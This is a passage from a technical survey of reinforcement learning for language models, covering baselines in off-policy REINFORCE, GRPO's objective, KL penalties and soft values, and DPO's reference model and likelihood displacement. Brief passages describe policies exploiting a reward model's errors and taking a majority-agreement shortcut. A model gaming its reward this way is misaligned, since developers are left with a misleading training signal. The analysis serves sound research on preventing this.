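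When the baseline equals the behavior policy's average reward, the push on each answer stays the same however far the policy moves, so the answer with the largest push ends up with all the probability, barring ties. With a higher baseline, the push on an answer grows as the answer becomes more probable, so the outcome depends on where the policy started. For example, with a baseline of 0.9, a policy that starts out almost certain of the wrong answer ends up giving it all the probability.

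With only three answers, the policy loses its variety before the baseline reaches the average reward. The loss is sudden when there are many answers, as Arnal and colleagues found in a test with 100 actions, random rewards and a behavior policy whose average reward was 0.54. The final policy still used many actions when the baseline was just under 0.54, but only one when it was 0.54. Over 40 rounds of 500 steps each, baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 led to worse policies than baselines of 0.5 or less, as the cutoff result predicts.

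### Language models trained 250 steps behind

Arnal and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 3 billion on the MATH dataset. The behavior policy generated eight answers per problem, each worth +1 if correct and −1 if wrong, and the baseline was the average reward for those eight answers plus a constant. Each training step used 128 answers, and the generating GPUs received new parameters every 250 steps, so the policy trained on 32,000 answers between one delivery of parameters and the next.

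As the shift rose toward 0 from below, training accuracy improved, and test accuracy improved somewhat less. At 0 and above, both collapsed, sooner with larger shifts. At exactly 0, the collapse came at the very end of training. To check that this was not chance, the researchers trained the Llama model seven times with a shift of 0 and seven times with −0.1. All seven runs at 0 collapsed, while training at −0.1 was more stable. Runs with a 3-billion-parameter Llama and with a larger set of competition problems supported the same conclusion.

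A shift of −0.1 changes the weights only slightly, from +1 and −1 to +1.1 and −0.9 on a problem that the behavior policy solves half the time.

The experiments match the predicted tipping point, but the theorem does not predict the drop in accuracy. With rewards of +1 and −1 and the average as the baseline, the answer with the largest push is always a correct one, so a policy with a separate score for each answer would end up always answering its training problems correctly. Arnal and colleagues attribute the drop to lost diversity, which a model needs to handle many different problems. Entropy fell faster with higher baselines. But the theorem leaves out the parameters that a language model's answers share, and the collapse must somehow depend on them.

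Decugis and colleagues found the opposite effect on entropy. In their online training with PPO's clipping, giving successes more weight than failures made entropy fall faster. A lowered baseline also favors successes, so its benefit for diversity may be limited to training on stale answers without clipping. (They list AsymRE among the methods that favor failures, which would be true of a raised baseline but not of the lowered one that Arnal and colleagues recommend.)

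### A pull toward the old answers or a push away

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, reached the same problem from the loss function. They showed that uncorrected off-policy REINFORCE minimizes

$$\text{constant} + R^+\,\mathrm{KL}(q^+,\pi) - R^-\,\mathrm{KL}(q^-,\pi) - b\,\mathrm{KL}(q,\pi)$$

Here $q^+$ is the behavior policy restricted to answers with positive rewards and reweighted by those rewards, and $q^-$ is the same for negative rewards. The factors $R^+$ and $R^-$ measure how much reward of each kind the data contain. The last term penalizes moving away from the behavior policy when the baseline is negative, and rewards moving away when it is positive. This term has no gradient when the trained policy matches the behavior policy, which is consistent with the on-policy theorem.

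No reward in the running example is negative, so with a baseline of 0 only the first KL term remains. The policy that minimizes it is $q^+$ = (0, 0.76, 0.24), the same final policy as before. Raising the baseline to 0.4 pushes the policy away from $q$ and onto the adequate answer.

Whether a baseline is positive depends on the reward scale. Adding 1 to every reward and to the baseline doesn't change any multiplier, but it does move weight between the terms of the formula.

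The loss term for negative rewards has no lower limit, so the policy can keep reducing the loss by driving the probability of one recorded wrong answer toward zero. In on-policy training, this pressure fades because the policy seldom samples an answer to which it assigns low probability. With stored data, training can keep reusing a wrong answer however unlikely it becomes. *ASymPO* (2026) points out that stale wrong answers can dominate the loss even if the advantages in a group add up to zero, because the log-probabilities of those answers have become so large in magnitude since they were sampled. Its method rescales each answer's log-probability, which avoids storing or recomputing the behavior policy's probabilities.

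A low enough baseline also removes the danger. With rewards of +1 and −1, a baseline of −1 gives wrong answers no weight, but then training learns nothing from them. Le Roux and colleagues instead give correct answers their full weight and multiply the weight of each wrong answer by

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{\pi(y|x)}{q(y|x)}\right)$$

A wrong answer therefore counts less and less as the policy learns to avoid it. They call the method Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE, or TOPR.

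"Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE" tests its method, TOPR, by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on GSM8K, using 16 solutions per problem that the model had written before training began. Uncorrected REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its output did not contain an answer in the required form. PPO made little progress because most of the data soon fell outside its clipping range. TOPR kept improving and beat training on correct answers alone.

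To find the best baseline for TOPR, Le Roux and colleagues used two sets of 50,000 answers, one with 10% correct and one with 50%. They describe each baseline by the share of the total weight that correct answers receive:

$$\tilde p = \frac{p\,(1-b)}{p\,(1-b) + (1-p)\,(1+b)}$$

where $p$ is the actual share of correct answers. On both sets, accuracy was highest when $\tilde p$ was around 10–20%, and it dropped markedly above 50%. For the half-correct set, that means a baseline of about 0.6 to 0.8.

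These results seem to contradict those of Arnal and colleagues. Setting the baseline to the average reward always makes $\tilde p$ 50%, so TOPR worked best with a baseline well above the average, while AsymRE needed one slightly below it. The difference probably comes from how the two methods weight wrong answers. AsymRE keeps lowering the probability of wrong answers that the policy has already abandoned, so a high baseline is dangerous. In TOPR this effect fades, so a developer can emphasize failures more safely. The setups also differ in that Le Roux and colleagues used one baseline for the whole dataset and made a single pass over the data, whereas Arnal and colleagues centered the baseline on each problem's own average and refreshed the data repeatedly.

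Choosing the data can have a similar effect to choosing the baseline. Le Roux and colleagues kept only the first correct solution out of 64 for each GSM8K problem and filled the rest of the dataset with random wrong ones. Over several rounds of training, this reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling.

### How GRPO copes with stale answers

In off-policy training, a group's mean reward estimates the average reward of the model that wrote the answers. GRPO's normal baseline is therefore at AsymRE's tipping point. Yao and colleagues tested what keeps GRPO from collapsing by removing its components one at a time. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with various delays between generating answers and training on them. Removing the importance weights made almost no difference, but removing the clipping as well, which leaves plain REINFORCE, led to collapse.

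Clipping controls runaway updates, but the usual limits on changes in token probabilities were stricter than necessary. Yao and colleagues widened them from 20% in either direction to a 60% fall or a 200% rise, and training became faster without becoming unstable, except when all the data came from the initial model.

They also showed that the group average arises naturally without any assumption about who wrote the answers. Start from the goal of raising the reward while staying close to the current policy $\pi_t$, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The best policy for that goal satisfies, for any two answers to the same prompt,

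$$r_1 - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1|x)}{\pi_t(y_1|x)} = r_2 - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2|x)}{\pi_t(y_2|x)}$$

We can use the squared difference between the two sides as a loss, summed over all pairs in a group, and take one gradient step from $\pi_t$. Both logarithms are zero at $\pi_t$, so each pair contributes only $r_1 - r_2$. Summing these differences over the pairs gives each answer a weight proportional to its reward minus the group mean.

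Each step therefore has a sensible target, but the sequence of steps can still end at the wrong policy. Yao and colleagues give an example with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1 and a behavior policy of (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The baseline is the average reward, 0.58, so the second answer gets a push of $0.6 \times 0.22 = 0.132$, while the best answer gets only $0.1 \times 0.42 = 0.042$. The policy ends up on the second-best answer, as Arnal and colleagues' theorem also predicts for this baseline. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not guarantee improvement or convergence, and their experiments cover only answers from older versions of the policy.

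### When the best policy stays put

In that derivation, the KL penalty is always measured against the current policy, so it is zero whenever training computes an update. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) keeps the reference model fixed and leaves the KL term in the reward. It examines whether the update is consistent, meaning that a policy at the optimum stays there on average.

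They prove that without a KL penalty, an update can be consistent only if it uses importance weights for whole answers. With a KL penalty, there is an alternative to these weights, which requires the baseline to equal the soft value at the optimum. The soft value is the best achievable reward on a prompt after subtracting the KL penalty.

If the reference model in the running example is the starting policy and $\beta$ is 0.5, the optimal policy is about (0.155, 0.615, 0.229) and the soft value is 0.585. At this policy, the reward minus the KL term, $r - \beta\log(\pi/\rho)$, is 0.585 for every answer, including the wrong one. Subtracting a baseline of 0.585 makes every multiplier zero, so it no longer matters which model generated the answers. With a baseline of 0.42, every multiplier would be +0.165, and training would move the policy away from the optimum and toward the behavior policy.

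The soft value doesn't have to be known in advance, because the KL-adjusted rewards are all equal at the optimum, so their average over any group is the soft value. Cao and colleagues show that, with this group average as the baseline, training amounts to reducing the variance of the KL-adjusted rewards among answers to the same prompt. Without the KL term, no policy could make all the multipliers zero, because the answers have different rewards.

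The argument requires that the policy's choices fully determine what happens. This holds for plain text, where the next state is the text so far plus one token, but not when a website or a user replies unpredictably. Consistency does not guarantee that training will find the optimum. Cao and colleagues prove a separate bound on the shortfall, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ prompts. The bound assumes that the optimizer fully minimizes the loss, that the optimum is among a finite set of candidate policies, and that the data cover the answers of every candidate. GRPO differs from the update they analyze in its importance weights, its division by the standard deviation and how it applies the KL penalty.

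### A lowered baseline as caution

It is hard for a dataset to cover every candidate policy. If the data contain few answers of some kind, they give little evidence about the reward for those answers, and training may overestimate it. Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ reduces this risk because it adds $\delta$ times an ordinary imitation loss on the behavior policy's answers, as Yao and colleagues also noted.

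Cao and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, this is equivalent to a game. For each candidate policy, an opponent chooses the reward function that makes the policy look worst compared with the behavior policy while still fitting the observed rewards reasonably well. Training then picks the policy that does best against this opponent. A policy that relies on rarely seen answers does badly, because the data contain little information about those answers, so the opponent can assign them low rewards. Researchers who study learning from fixed datasets call this approach pessimism.

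Pessimism greatly relaxes the coverage requirement. The trained policy does nearly as well as any comparison policy whose answers the data cover well, even if the data cover other candidates poorly. But the policy learns slowly when the best answer is rare. In the running example without a KL penalty, the excellent answer was at 0.67 after 20 rounds with a baseline of −1, compared with 0.96 with a baseline of 0.

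In Cao and colleagues' theorem, the right amount of caution, $\delta$, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as data accumulate. For eight answers to each of 10,000 prompts, $\delta$ is about 0.004, much smaller than the 0.1 that Arnal and colleagues used, but the theorem's constants are not tuned for practice and the reward scales differ. The theorem requires that blending any two candidate policies, by multiplying powers of their probabilities, gives another candidate, which may not hold for a neural network of fixed size. It also relies on the KL term, which Arnal and colleagues left out, so it supports lowering the baseline but does not directly explain their results.

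## The KL penalty and the reward an answer needs to gain probability

At the optimum that Cao and colleagues studied, every answer has the same reward after subtracting the KL penalty. This shared level is called the soft value. An answer ends up more likely than it was under the reference model if its reward before the penalty is above the soft value, and less likely if it is below.

### The best policy under a penalty

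For one prompt, the goal is to maximize the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model $\rho$:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\, r(x,y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y|x)\, \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

To find the maximum, take a candidate policy that multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\rho(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \rho(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

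Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta\log Z + \beta\log(\pi^*/\rho)$, and substituting this for $r$ in $J$ leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy and its score, the soft value $\beta\log Z$, is the highest possible. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, use the same fact to measure how far a policy is from its target. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) adds that the maximizer is unique and gives every answer nonzero probability, as long as the reference model does.

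Dividing $\pi^*$ by $\rho$ and taking logarithms shows what happens to each answer:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)} = \frac{r(x,y) - \beta\log Z}{\beta}$$

The left side is positive exactly when the reward exceeds the soft value. With the starting policy of the running example as the reference model, the results are:

| $\beta$ | Soft value | Wrong (reward 0) | Adequate (0.8) | Excellent (1) |
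|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.465 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.585 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.813 | below 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.05 | 0.888 | below 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

The adequate answer has a reward of 0.8, and its probability rises from 0.40 to 0.62 at $\beta = 0.5$ but falls from 0.40 to 0.35 at $\beta = 0.1$. Its probability doesn't change at a $\beta$ of about 0.112, where the soft value is also 0.8. The soft value approaches 0.42, the reference model's average reward, when the KL penalty is very strong, and 1, the highest reward available, when the penalty is very weak.

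The reward an answer needs to gain probability also depends on the reference model. If the reference model gave the three answers probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the soft value at $\beta = 0.5$ would be 0.897, and the adequate answer's probability would fall from 0.30 to 0.25. Replacing the reference model partway through training therefore changes the reward an answer needs.

Subtracting an ordinary baseline does not change which answers gain probability. If 0.42 is subtracted from every reward, the soft value also falls by 0.42, so every answer stays on the same side of it. The arbitrary constant in a Bradley–Terry reward model cancels in the same way. The scale of the rewards still matters, because multiplying them all by ten has the same effect on the final policy as dividing $\beta$ by ten.

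An answer can still gain probability early in training and lose it later when there is a KL penalty. The average on-policy update to answer $k$'s score is still $\pi_k(R_k - \bar R)$, but $R$ is now $r - \beta\log(\pi/\rho)$ instead of the plain reward. The penalty is zero at the start, so $\bar R$ starts at 0.42 and the adequate answer's score rises, even at $\beta = 0.1$. As the policy improves, $\bar R$ climbs from 0.42 to the soft value of 0.813.

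### Above the bar but still rare

An answer can earn enough reward to gain probability and still end up with very little. At $\beta = 0.5$, a reward of 1 multiplies the reference probability by 2.3. If the reference model writes an answer with that reward once in a million attempts, its probability would rise to only 2.3 in a million.

*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) examines this problem in distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. Distillation tends to remove rare behaviors. If the distilled model then serves as the reference model, the policy seldom samples those behaviors, and the KL penalty counteracts any increase in their probability. Suppose an answer has a probability of one in a million under the reference model and the policy has raised it to 1%. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is 9.2, so at $\beta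 = 0.5$ the penalty is 4.6, far more than a reward of 1 can offset.

Cha and Cho compared distilling a model before training it on preferences with doing the two steps in the opposite order. They tested this first on simple mixtures of bell curves and then on the SmolLM2 family of language models. The models distilled first received substantially lower rewards.

### In the reward or in the loss

Developers can subtract the KL penalty from the reward before computing the advantage, or add it to the training loss as a separate term. Lambert notes that PPO traditionally does the first and GRPO the second. Like PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ put the penalty in the reward, according to *SeRL* (2025).

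A penalty inside the reward can change the sign of an advantage. Suppose training at $\beta = 0.5$ has moved the policy from (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), where the average reward is 0.7 and the divergence is 0.258. With the value baseline, the advantage is

$$\underbrace{r - \bar r}_{\text{reward part}} \;+\; \underbrace{\beta\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) - \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}\Big]}_{\text{penalty part}}$$

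*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) breaks the weight on a sample into the same parts. For the three answers they come to:

| Answer | Reward part | Penalty part | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | −0.70 | +0.59 | −0.11 |
| Adequate | +0.10 | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| Excellent | +0.30 | −0.42 | −0.12 |

The excellent answer has the highest reward, but its advantage is negative because its probability of 0.30 has risen above the target of 0.23. If the penalty were a separate term in the loss, the answer's advantage would remain +0.30 and the penalty term would lower its probability.

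On average, the two placements have the same effect if the code computes the gradient of the divergence correctly. Either way, the excellent answer's score falls by $0.036\alpha$ per draw. Individual updates still differ because clipping and division by the standard deviation act on the advantage, so they affect the penalty when it is part of the advantage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that for text, the reward usually arrives at the end of the answer, while the penalty is spread over its tokens.

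Many implementations get the gradient of the loss term wrong. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own answers, so a change in the parameters affects both the log-ratio of each answer and how often the policy draws it. Automatic differentiation of a sampled estimate captures only the first effect. Tang and Munos worked out what this does to three common estimates:

| Estimate in the loss | Average gradient |
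|---|---|
| $\log(\pi/\rho)$ | Zero |
| $\rho/\pi - 1 - \log(\rho/\pi)$, used by GRPO | That of the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\rho,\pi)$ |
| $\tfrac12[\log(\pi/\rho)]^2$ | That of the intended divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)$ |

The gradient of the first estimate is $\nabla\log\pi$, which averages to zero for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, so a penalty that uses this estimate only adds noise. The third estimate is a biased measure of the divergence but has the right gradient.

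*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested the first two estimates in both the reward and the loss. It trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH problems, using RLOO with five answers per prompt. The simple log-ratio was stable in the reward, where its gradient is correct, but caused instability in the loss at several values of $\beta$. GRPO's estimate was stable in the loss but led to partial or complete collapse in the reward at every $\beta$ tested.

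Of the two stable versions, the one with the log-ratio in the reward produced better models. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen's scores were higher by 6.21% in relative terms on mathematics and by 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama's were higher by 15.94% and 3.65%. But the two penalties are not equally strong at the same $\beta$, and lowering $\beta$ improved results for both. Some of the gap may therefore come from the strength of the penalty rather than the accuracy of the gradient.

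### What GRPO aims for

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where GRPO's combination of a reversed penalty and standardized rewards leads. They looked for policies that GRPO would leave unchanged, ignoring clipping. In large groups, such a policy satisfies

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{\rho(y|x)}{1 - \dfrac{r(x,y) - \bar r}{\beta\,\sigma}}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the policy's own rewards. The denominator is below 1 when $r$ is above $\bar r$, so an answer gains probability over the reference model exactly when it beats the final policy's average reward. That average takes the place of the soft value.

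Dividing by the standard deviation turns the penalty strength from $\beta$ into $\beta\sigma$. As the policy concentrates on a few similarly rewarded answers, $\sigma$ shrinks and the anchor weakens. In the running example with $\beta = 0.5$, the effective strength starts at 0.21 and ends at 0.12. The table shows what each change does to the final policy:

| Objective at $\beta = 0.5$ | Bar | Wrong | Adequate | Excellent |
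|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard KL penalty | 0.585 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| Reversed penalty, no division | 0.685 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| GRPO (reversed penalty, with division) | 0.897 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.72 |

The adequate answer gains probability under the first two objectives but loses almost half its probability under GRPO. In this example, most of the difference comes from the division.

Vojnovic and Yun found exact formulas for the case with only two possible answers. Suppose the reference model gives the better answer a probability of 0.01, the rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The standard objective raises the better answer's probability to 7%. GRPO raises it to 51% with groups of two and to 80% with very large groups. If the rewards were 0.01 and 0 instead, the standard objective would barely change the policy, but GRPO's result would be the same because the division removes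 the scale of the rewards.

The optimum would return to its standard form if GRPO used the intended KL divergence and dropped the division. Changing only the divergence can leave more than one solution. These formulas treat an answer as a single choice, but GRPO applies its penalty token by token. Tang and Munos show that the resulting gradient is not the gradient of any standard divergence between distributions over whole answers, so the formulas indicate a tendency but cannot predict a language model's exact probabilities.

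### Why developers use the anchor

A reward model learns from a limited set of answers, most of which resemble the reference model's own. Its scores are less reliable for answers unlike these, and a policy trained hard enough will learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates. The KL penalty limits this by keeping the policy within what *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the reward proxy's "reliable domain". Cha and Cho list two further purposes: stabilizing the optimization and preventing the model from forgetting what it learned earlier.

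This protection has limits, since the optimal policy weights each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the running example had a fourth answer, nonsense that the reference model writes once in a million attempts. If the reward model mistakenly scored it 10, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.5$ would give it a probability of 99%. The soft value would jump to 3.1, which is higher than the excellent answer's reward, so even that answer would lose probability. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues more generally that a KL penalty does not solve the problem when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution.

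Anchors can also help when there is no reward model. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trains a model without answer keys by rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. The policy could earn full reward by giving the same answer every time. The method applies the reward and the KL penalty only to the reasoning before the final answer. If forcing agreement requires distorting a fixed share of the reasoning tokens, the penalty grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning, which discourages the shortcut.

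### Why recipes for checkable tasks drop it

A program that compares a final answer with the correct one is just as accurate far from the reference model as close to it, so the main reason for the KL penalty largely disappears. *DAPO* (2025) adds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point, so restricting that movement is unnecessary. Its recipe replaces the reward model with a rule that gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with this recipe scored 50% on AIME 2024, but the paper does not separately test the effect of removing the penalty.

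*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, one with a KL penalty in the reward, one with a KL penalty in the loss, and one with neither. The version with neither had the most stable training and the best average over three benchmarks, and its answers grew longest. Dropping the penalty also saved computation and left fewer settings to tune.

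The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.001$ with no penalty in the second of two training stages for a 7-billion-parameter model. The penalty pulled the policy back until its divergence from the original model was close to zero, and stalled its progress on AIME 2024.

The length of the answers is one likely reason that such a small $\beta$ had so much effect. If each of 10,000 tokens contributes 0.05 to the divergence, the total is 500, and at $\beta = 0.001$ the penalty is 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer.

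*QwenLong-L1* (2025), a recipe for reasoning over long documents, also removed the KL penalty to encourage exploration. *Olmo 3* (2025) trained without a KL loss too, and its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model moved gradually away from the reference model while its reward rose steadily. But the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept the penalty and also reported substantial improvements.

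With rewards of 0 and 1, removing the KL penalty does not change which answers count as good. If the reference model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, the soft value is between 0 and 1 at every $\beta$, so under the standard objective correct answers gain probability and wrong ones lose it. The penalty does preserve the relative probabilities of correct answers. If the reference model writes one correct solution three times as often as another, the optimal policy keeps that ratio. Without the penalty, every mixture of correct solutions gets the same reward, and chance and the details of the optimizer determine which ones survive.

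A small penalty can still help on checkable tasks when the training answers are out of date. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic game with answers from policies up to 5, 10 or 20 steps old. Some runs were unstable without a penalty. At $\beta = 0.005$, adding the penalty kept training stable, both as a log-ratio in the reward and as GRPO's estimate in the loss, although neither has the correct gradient on old answers.

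## The reference model in direct preference optimization

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty turns rewards into probabilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) inverts it to compute rewards from a policy's probabilities. The paper's method, DPO, trains a language model on recorded human choices, with no separate reward model and no sampling of answers during training.

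### From the best policy to a loss on pairs

Rearranged, the formula makes the reward the sum of the soft value, $\beta\log Z$, and the implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi^*/\rho)$, which measures how much more likely the best policy makes an answer than the reference model does. Nobody can compute the soft value exactly for a language model, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and two answers to the same prompt share the same $Z$, so it cancels:

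$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\rho(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l|x)}{\rho(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. DPO puts the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$ and minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the recorded pairs:

$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\rho(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\rho(y_l|x)}\right)$$

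This is the loss that InstructGPT's developers used for their reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score.

In the running example at $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy's implicit rewards are −0.585 for the wrong answer, +0.215 for the adequate one and +0.415 for the excellent one. Each is the true reward minus the soft value of 0.585, so the predicted preferences stay the same. An implicit reward of zero means the policy gives an answer the same probability as the reference model does.

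### What one pair does

Each training step moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\;\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w|x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l|x)\big]$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the current implicit rewards of the two answers. The bracket pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, with equal force. The human label alone decides which is which. The factor $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ is the probability that the current implicit rewards assign to the wrong ranking. It lies between 0 and 1, so it can weaken the push but never reverse it. The reference model appears only in this factor.

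The policy's gap is $\Delta = \log\pi(y_w|x) - \log\pi(y_l|x)$, and $\Delta_\rho$ is the same gap for the reference model. The factor is $\sigma(\beta(\Delta_\rho - \Delta))$. Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every pair begins with a factor of ½. The factor shrinks as the policy's gap grows beyond the reference model's. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model degenerate.

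The factor can shrink while the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, give an example with $\beta = 1$, $\Delta_\rho = -3$ and $\Delta = -1$. The reference model makes the rejected answer 20 times as likely as the preferred one, and training has cut that to 2.7 times. The factor has already dropped to 0.12 because DPO compares the policy with the reference model, not with the raters' ranking. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states formally that the preference DPO fits compares policy-to-reference ratios, not the policy's own probabilities.

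The difference is large in practice. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) reports results on held-out pairs for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. When the model was trained with $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit reward ranked 71.8% of the pairs correctly, but the policy gave the preferred answer the higher probability in only 49.5%. With $\beta = 0.005$, the figures were 76.6% and 70.4%.

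### How a preferred answer loses probability

The loss depends only on how likely the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one. If both start with a probability of 0.4 and training lowers the preferred answer to 0.2 and the rejected one to 0.05, the preferred answer becomes four times as likely as the rejected one, and the loss falls. The 0.55 of probability that the two answers lost has gone to other answers.

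This was possible because $Z$ cancels. Suppose the data for the running example compare only the adequate answer with the excellent one. Then a policy that assigns probability 0.90 to the wrong answer, 0.073 to the adequate one and 0.027 to the excellent one has the same loss as the best policy, which assigns 0.16 to the wrong answer. Comparisons involving the wrong answer would rule this out, but a real dataset contains only a few of the possible answers to each prompt.

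*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred answers. Such a fall is not always a failure, because the harm depends on which answers gain probability. In the running example at $\beta = 0.1$, the adequate answer beats the wrong one in most comparisons, but it should still lose a little probability to the excellent one.

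If every answer had its own adjustable score, training on a pair with DPO would always make the preferred answer more likely, because it would raise that answer's score, lower the rejected answer's and leave the others unchanged. Displacement, in which the preferred answer becomes less likely, can therefore happen on a single pair only when answers share parameters. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of an internal vector with a vector for that token. Suppose the token vectors are (2, 0) for "No", (2, 1) for "Never" and (−2, −1) for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal vector along their difference, (0, −1), in which the first coordinate cancels because both tokens share it. One unit of movement leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. If the probabilities of "No",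 "Never" and "Yes" were 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, they become 0.41, 0.03 and 0.56, so "No" is less likely than before.

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt that called for a one-token reply, and averaged the results over ten such prompts. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

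A larger experiment trained models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers per prompt, and the labels favored refusals. The models were already fairly cautious, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

According to the paper's theory, pairs whose answers have similar internal representations cause the drop. A score based on this similarity correctly predicted which subsets of a standard preference dataset would cause the largest drops, while the edit distance between the two answers did not. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised refusal rates. Adding an ordinary imitation loss on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*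 (2026) likewise finds that such a loss largely prevents the drop.

Without a remedy, the decline tends to continue. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass over the data kept losing it in each of the next three passes. A modified loss, which strengthens the pull toward the reference model as a preferred answer's probability falls, cut this to 4.21%. Unlike DPO, on-policy training has a built-in check, because if "Yes" becomes common, the policy will sample it and the grader will mark it down.

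### When the reference model outweighs the majority

Raters often disagree, so the same pair of answers can appear in the data with either one marked as better. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that, on average, DPO then raises an answer's probability when the answer wins more often than the implicit rewards predict.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$, and the reference model gives $a$ a probability of 0.3 and $b$ 0.7. At the start of training the implicit rewards are equal and predict that $a$ wins half the time, so the average update favors $a$. The updates balance once the prediction reaches 60%, which happens when

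$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the right side is 0.64 and $a$ ends with a probability of 0.39, so the policy still usually gives the answer that most raters like less. Each label determines the direction of its own update, but the reference model helps determine the probability at which the updates balance.

| $\beta$ | Final probability of $a$ |
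|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 |

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) proves that a small enough $\beta$ overcomes any finite bias in the reference model. In this example, the majority's answer becomes the more likely one when $\beta$ is below about 0.48, but at 0.1 the model almost never gives the answer that 40% of raters preferred. A $\beta$ of 0.32 reproduces the raters' split. A prompt on which the reference model was evenly divided would need a $\beta$ of 1, so no single value works for every prompt.

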